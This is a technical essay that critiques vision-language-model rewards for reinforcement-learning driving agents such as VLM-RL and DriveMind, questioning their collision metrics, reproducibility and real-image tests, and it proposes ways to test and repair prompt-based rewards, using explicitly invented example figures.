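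A car can have a lower collision rate per episode just because its episodes are shorter. If one car drives 1,000 metres per episode and crashes in 40 episodes out of 100, and another drives 500 metres per episode and crashes in 20 out of 100, the second has half the collision rate, but both crash 0.4 times per kilometre. The second car's episodes may be shorter because it leaves its lane or gets stuck before hitting anything.

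The method of averaging collisions per kilometre can widen the difference. In the 2024 results, VLM-RL's collision rate and distance imply 0.38 collisions per kilometre, but the reported figure is 2.5. The agent that learned only from a collision penalty has a reported figure of 14,009 per kilometre, although it collided in 1.3% of episodes. These figures would make sense if they were averages of the rates for individual episodes.

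Under that method, early crashes dominate the average. A crash after 50 metres counts as 20 per kilometre. If the next episode lasts 3,000 metres without a crash, the average of the two rates is 10 per kilometre, although the actual rate is one crash in 3,050 metres, or 0.33 per kilometre. If the 2026 results use the same method, DriveVLM-RL could crash in fewer episodes but earlier in them, and so have a slightly higher crash rate per kilometre.

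So the halved collision rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and the per-kilometre figures are weak evidence against it. Total collisions divided by total distance would be a better measure than either. Counting the episodes that ended with a lane departure or a stuck car would also help, since these endings lower the collision rate without improving the driving.

### Whether DriveMind's results can be reproduced

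Wasif and colleagues compare DriveMind with 14 other methods, and write that all of them used the same hardware, network architectures and hyperparameters. But the results for the 14 methods match those that VLM-RL's developers had published earlier, apart from rounding and one standard deviation for LORD-Speed, which is 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in the other. VLM-RL's distance, for example, is 2,028.2 metres with a standard deviation of 96.6 in both papers.

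Retraining 14 methods on another computer wouldn't reproduce 70 averages to the last digit, because training involves random choices. Even repeated tests of one finished agent would usually vary a little with the traffic. Wasif and colleagues almost certainly copied the published figures. Reusing published results is common and can be reasonable, but then the statement about identical conditions is wrong, and the comparison with VLM-RL is between results from two laboratories that used different inputs and possibly different traffic.

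The settings for DriveMind itself are also uncertain:

| Setting | One part of the paper | Another part |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the language score | Much smaller than that of the vehicle-state product | Equal, both 1 |
| Replay buffer | 100,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Automatic adjustment of the entropy weight | Yes | Not explicitly enabled |
| Policy updates | Every step | Every two steps |

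The list of hyperparameters includes "policy noise", "noise clip" and delayed policy updates, which are standard settings for the algorithm TD3 but have no obvious role in soft actor-critic. The paper also lists two RTX 3070 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, although that model normally has 8. A mistake about the graphics cards wouldn't change the driving, but the weight of the language score could, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess it. Wasif and colleagues describe their code in some detail but don't link to it.

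DriveMind's collision speed, one of the main results, is printed as 0.01 km/h with a standard deviation of 0.07 over three runs, which can't be right. Speeds can't be negative, so three values that average 0.01 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.02. The 0.07 may be a misprint or the standard deviation over individual episodes. If it was calculated over episodes, the other standard deviations in that row might have been too, and the calculations above would need redoing.

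In DriveMind's training curves, the collision rate peaks near 0.9 and ends near 0.75. Wasif and colleagues describe this as fewer crashes per time step, but an episode ends at its first crash, so the figure is much more likely to be the share of episodes with a collision. As with VLM-RL, that share is compatible with a high success rate on short test routes, but it is harder to reconcile with the reported interval between collisions. A total reward of 3,000 to 4,000 per episode, at about 0.6 per step, implies episodes of roughly 5,000 to 6,700 steps. If three-quarters of them include a crash, there should be one every 6,700 to 8,900 steps, whereas the paper reports an interval of tens of thousands of steps.

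Wasif and colleagues also say they test in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5, but they report driving results only for Town 2. The missing results matter because VLM-RL's scores were uneven in the other towns.

The best defence of DriveMind is that the experiments on its own components don't depend on the copied baselines. The drop from 97% to 67% compares agents from one laboratory, presumably with the same settings, although it is unclear what those settings were. An error in the documentation doesn't necessarily mean an error in the experiment. This defence reasonably supports the claim that the language score helps DriveMind, but not the claim that DriveMind beats VLM-RL.

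The VLM-RL paper is also inconsistent, giving three different rules for turning a language score into a target speed. The main text maps scores from −0.03 to 0 onto targets from zero to the maximum speed. One appendix multiplies the maximum speed by 1 minus the score, which gives a target of 100% to 103% of the maximum in every scene. The program in another appendix rescales the score but then multiplies the maximum speed by the raw score, so the target would be close to zero or negative.

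The published plots fit only the version in the main text. A car that stops behind a stationary vehicle gets its highest reward of the episode, which couldn't happen if the target were always the maximum. If the target were near zero, the agent would have little incentive to drive at 19 km/h. Huang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can check which rule they used.

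## Testing a prompt before and after training

VLM-RL's released code can show which target-speed rule its agents used, but not whether its two prompt sentences reward good driving. A designer can check much of this before training by scoring images with CLIP, which takes about a second for several hundred images, whereas a full DriveMind run takes about 56 hours.

### Ranking labelled images

The easiest test uses pairs of images of the same street, one safe and one unsafe. The images should be in the format the scorer will receive during training, such as bird's-eye views if the system scores those. For each pair, the designer checks whether the unsafe image gets the lower language score, which would happen half the time by chance.

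Here is a small example for VLM-RL's two prompts. All the scores are invented.

| Street | Safe image | Score | Unsafe image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Cars in a queue | −0.010 | Two cars colliding | −0.060 |
| Wide street | Clear road | 0.010 | Car against a lamp post | −0.040 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian on the kerb | −0.012 | Pedestrian in the road | −0.011 |
| Narrow street | Parked cars | −0.025 | Cyclist squeezed between cars | −0.028 |

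The ranking is right in three of the four pairs (75%). If the designer compares every unsafe image with every safe one, the ranking is right in 14 of 16 comparisons (88%). The second figure is higher because the two crash images score below all the others, which partly hides the failure at the crossing. Separate results for each kind of hazard would show that the prompts don't work for pedestrians, whom neither prompt mentions.

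The size of the scores matters as well as their order. With VLM-RL's score limits, the target speed at the crossing rises from 60% to 63% of the maximum when the pedestrian steps into the road. On the narrow street the scores are in the right order, but the parked cars alone bring the target down to 17%, so the agent would learn to crawl past them.

A real test needs many more streets. If 90 of 100 independent pairs are right, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from three streets provide much less evidence than a thousand independent frames would.

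It also helps to label each image twice, first from the image alone and then after watching the video around it. If the label changes, rewording the prompt won't help, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to label it correctly.

A prompt's failure on this test is a good reason not to train with it, but a prompt that passes may still not produce a good driving agent. Baumli and colleagues found that more accurate rewards produced more capable agents, but in VLM-RL's comparison of CLIP sizes, driving didn't improve steadily as the models got larger.

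### Paraphrases and swapped prompts

The next step is to repeat the test with other wordings. "Two cars have collided with each other on the road" could become "two vehicles have crashed" or "there is a crash between two cars". If the original wording is right for 85% of pairs and most paraphrases for about 60%, the original probably suited these particular images by luck. The designer should therefore choose the wording on one set of streets and measure its accuracy on another. A prompt generator can supply the paraphrases by describing the same scene several times.

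If the ideal and present prompts have equal weights, swapping them only changes the sign of every score, which makes the swap a poor test of the prompts. A prompt pair that was right 75% of the time must be right 25% of the time after the swap, whatever the sentences mean. Any other result points to ties, unequal weights or a bug.

Changing the meaning of one sentence is more informative. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the VLM-RL team, did this for agents that follow instructions in games. They took recordings that matched an instruction, then negated the instruction, reversed the recording or cut off part of it. The altered pairs no longer matched, but their similarity scores stayed high.

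For driving, the designer could change the prompt to "two cars have not collided with each other on the road". If the images still rank in nearly the same order, the scorer is responding to the cars, the road and perhaps the word "collided", but not to the meaning of the whole sentence.

### Scoring whole drives

The designer also has to compare whole drives. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning. Two of the first four are easy to apply to a prompt pair. One tests whether the reward ranks drives as people would, and the other measures the reward's risk tolerance.

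Suppose a designer records four drives in steps of 0.05 seconds. The numbers are again invented. The "language only" column is the sum of the language scores over each drive. The last column is that sum plus 0.6 for every step in which the car moves, a bonus that stands in for the vehicle-state terms, minus 100 for a crash.

| Drive | Steps | Score per step | Language only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
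| Reaches its destination, 200 m away | 600 | 0.04 | 24 | 384 |
| Crashes halfway | 300 | 0.04 | 12 | 92 |
| Leaves its lane early, without a crash | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 64 |
| Stays parked on a clear street | 1,800 | 0.06 | 108 | 108 |

The language score ranks parking above crashing, a test that most of the published rewards failed. But it also ranks parking far above arriving, so the prompt pair can't be the whole reward. The full reward corrects this but still scores the crash above the harmless lane departure. Raising the crash penalty to 130 lowers the crash's score to 62 and puts all four drives in a sensible order. If negative scores made it worthwhile to end an episode early, this comparison would show that too, because the lane departure would score above the completed drive.

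For the second check, Knox and colleagues look for the success probability p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

With the higher penalty, 108 = 384p + 62(1 − p), so p is 1/7. The reward is indifferent between staying parked and a policy that crashes on six drives out of seven. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance per crash:

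(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length = (1/6 + 1/2) × 200 m ≈ 133 m

The reward therefore ranks all four drives correctly, but an agent can still offset the penalty for a crash by driving 133 metres. Raising that distance to 1,000 kilometres would require a penalty of about 1.4 million, which would probably teach an untrained agent to stay parked.

These returns are undiscounted, as Knox and colleagues recommend for judging which behavior a reward encourages. The designer should also calculate them with the agent's discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the return from the start is about 54 for the drive that crashes and 6 for the parked car. The penalty is discounted less as the crash approaches, so the agent may still learn to brake, but the risk of a distant crash gives it almost no reason to stay parked.

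### Training with control rewards

If the prompt passes these tests, the designer can train an agent with it. Other agents should train with rewards that keep everything except the meaning of the prompts:

- A constant, equal to the average language score. This keeps the incentive to stay in the episode but removes all information about the scene. In VLM-RL it would produce a fixed target speed.
- Shuffled prompts. Each scene gets a prompt pair that the generator wrote for a randomly chosen scene. With only one fixed pair, the designer can shuffle the scores among the stored images instead.
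- Prompts from one other scene, such as a blocked lane, for the whole run. These are fluent sentences about driving, but they rarely fit.

If the real prompts do no better than the constant reward, the extra reward may have helped, but the language probably didn't. If they beat the constant but not the prompts from another scene, writing new prompts for each scene adds little.

A related experiment in *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows why controls are necessary. Soft actor-critic agents trained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, succeeded 37% of the time. Adding a small reward for the match between image and instruction lowered this to 28%. In a third version, the image and text embeddings first passed through fixed random networks, which should destroy most of the correspondence between them, and the agents succeeded 24% of the time.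 Both versions with a language reward therefore did worse than the one without. The four-point difference between the real and scrambled match came entirely from two tasks involving windows.

Another useful control rewards the agent for something unrelated to language. Huang, Liu and colleagues used a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in three games with sparse rewards. Their two agents with language rewards scored 41% and 49% below the agent with this bonus, while an agent with neither reward scored 28% below it. On average, the language rewards lowered scores compared with using neither, even though the researchers had tuned the scorers on expert play.

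Running three controls five times each would occupy DriveMind's server for about 35 days. The constant control is the best one to run first because it needs no generator or scorer and tests the most obvious alternative explanation.

### Comparing the score with the driving

During training, the designer should log the language score separately, next to collisions per kilometre and progress along fixed routes. DriveMind's published training curves include collisions, completed routes and total reward but not the language score, so readers can't tell whether it rose along with the driving. In another invented example, the two part after 600,000 steps:

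| Training steps | Language score per step | Routes completed | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.05 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 0.07 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 800,000 | 0.09 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.8 |

The total reward might keep rising throughout. The problem won't show up in the collision count either, because the car has learned to linger where the street looks clear. The designer should go back to the version from 600,000 steps and watch the highest-scoring parts of the later drives. If the system writes new prompts during training, the log should also include scores from one fixed pair of prompts.

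Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward encourages a bad habit by taking a recorded drive that contains the habit, changing the drive as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two returns. If the car waits on a clear street for 20 seconds, or 400 steps, with a reward of 0.11 per step, the wait adds 44 to its undiscounted return. Unless a time penalty or something similar outweighs this, the reward encourages the car to wait.

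They also recommend defining the true reward separately from any extra reward meant to guide learning, and reporting the return from each. They looked closely at eight papers that used such guidance, and none explicitly separated the two. By their standards, VLM-RL's reward term for staying near the centre of the lane would count as guidance, since a good driver sometimes has to leave the centre.

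### DriveMind's test on real images

Wasif and colleagues tested DriveMind's language score outside the simulator on 10,000 frames from BDD100K, a collection of dash-cam recordings. A separate model converted each frame into a coloured bird's-eye view. The policy then took one control step without a route to follow, and the researchers recorded the score.

| | CARLA Town 2 | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
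| Average score | 0.130 | 0.118 |
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Frames with a positive score | 88.0% | 77.4% |
| Frames with a negative score | 12.0% | 22.6% |

Wasif and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with two standard measures. The Wasserstein distance was 0.028, about a third of the standard deviation in CARLA. It measures how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value, was 0.105. They call both values low and conclude that DriveMind's "learned semantic objectives transfer effectively".

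The KS statistic and the rise in negative scores are the same finding. The share of scores below zero rose by 10.6 percentage points (0.106), which matches the KS statistic apart from rounding, so the two distributions differ about as much at zero as they do anywhere. Zero is where the score changes from a reward to a penalty, and almost twice as many real frames fall below it.

The effect of a 0.028 shift in the score depends on how the system uses the score. The shift would change the target speed by 9% of the maximum under DriveVLM-RL's example limits and by 93% under VLM-RL's. It matters less in DriveMind because DriveMind adds the score to its reward.

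The more serious problem is that nobody labelled the frames as safe or unsafe. If we randomly shuffled the 10,000 real scores among the frames, a crash might receive the score of an empty road. Both distances would stay the same, as would any other comparison of the score distributions, even though the scores would no longer contain any information about the scenes.

For the same reason, the extra negative scores, about 1,060 frames, aren't necessarily errors. American streets may contain more hazards than a small simulated town, so lower scores could be correct. The model that draws the bird's-eye views might also have misplaced cars, or the prompts might not have suited the frames. Wasif and colleagues don't report which prompts they used for each frame or how often the novelty trigger fired.

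The test provides some evidence that real images don't push the score far outside its usual range. A score far outside that range would be a useful warning before deployment. The test can't establish that the score ranks real scenes correctly, and isolated frames can't show what the car would do next. Labelling 200 frames that scored negative and 200 that scored positive would improve the test with little effort. The designer could then estimate what percentage of the negative scores belong to real hazards, with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points.

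### Repairing a prompt that fails

The fix depends on which test the prompt failed. If it fails only on whole drives, the reward needs another term. If it still ranks images wrongly after being reworded, the designer can adjust the scorer or replace the score with another kind of reward.

**Aligning the scorer.** FuRL keeps the image-text model frozen and adds a small trainable network after each of its two encoders. It trains these networks on images from successful and failed attempts with the loss

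L = max(0, r(failed) − r(successful) + δ)

where r is the similarity reward and δ is the margin by which the successful image should win. The labelled pairs from the first test could serve the same purpose. With a margin of 0.02, the invented junction pair has a loss of 0 because its scores are already far enough apart. The crossing pair has a loss of 0.021, so training would push its scores apart in the right direction.

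On the robot-arm tasks, the complete method succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 28% for the unmodified language reward. Part of the gain came from a second agent, trained only on task success, which Fu and colleagues had take turns controlling the arm. This helped the first agent when a misleading reward had left it stuck. Adding the second agent without alignment raised success to 54%, and alignment added the other 22 points. With CLIP as the scorer, the complete method raised success from 38% to 70%.

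FuRL also teaches the scorer to rank later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. That makes sense for opening a drawer but not for driving, because the end of a safe trip doesn't look safer than the middle. A driving version would need safety labels and separate test streets. *Preference VLM* (2025) likewise finds the plain cosine reward too coarse for robot manipulation and argues for fine-tuning vision-language models with human feedback.

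A false positive is a reward for behaviour that doesn't satisfy the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues compared an artificial reward that missed some real successes with one that gave small bonuses in the wrong places, and the misplaced bonuses did more damage. Their method for reducing false positives, BiMI, gives a single reward when the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and reduces that reward the more often the similarity for that instruction has exceeded the threshold. If it has done so 30% of the time, the reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

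For one of the two language-reward agents, BiMI raised the score by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge and 199% in Minigrid but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. The reported average improvement of 67% therefore comes mostly from Minigrid.

I would be cautious about carrying this over to driving.

In a game with sparse rewards, missing a reward has little effect on the agent's behavior, but in VLM-RL the car learns to wait when a score is wrongly low. Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have very sparse rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. A one-time reward also suits a finished subtask better than safety, which the car must maintain for the whole drive.

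**Asking for preferences.** Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, show a vision-language model two images and ask which is closer to the goal. The model first describes and compares them, then gives a label, and the system discards pairs that it can't separate. A small reward network learns from the remaining labels. If it gives the images rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is

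exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Whenever the network changes, the system recalculates every reward in the replay buffer, so the same objective applies to old and new experience. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including folding cloth and opening a drawer, and report much better results than they got by using CLIP scores or asking the model for a number directly. None of the tasks involves traffic, and the method assumes that an image or a sequence of images shows how good a state is.

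A successor, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), compares short segments of behaviour by their first, middle and last frames, because a single frame leaves out too much. This would suit driving better, since three frames can show a pedestrian moving into the road.

Newer models still misjudge results. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that successfully pulled a drawer open but received only 2 out of 5 from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics and estimating progress. Labels from such a model need the same ranking test as CLIP's scores.

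*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write a set of reward functions in Python and trains a policy with each one. People then watch pairs of driving clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turns these choices into scores. GPT-4 then uses the viewers' comments to modify or combine the more successful functions, and the cycle repeats.

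People judge the resulting behaviour, so a reward that produces a parked car should lose at the first comparison. A designer can also read the code and check whether it includes pedestrians. But the code needs access to quantities such as speed and distance, and every candidate requires a full training run. The process is also a systematic form of the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn about, since it selects rewards that work with one learning algorithm in one simulator. Revolve's weaker results outside the training town would be expected if that had happened, so its candidates should be tested in several towns before anyone chooses between them.
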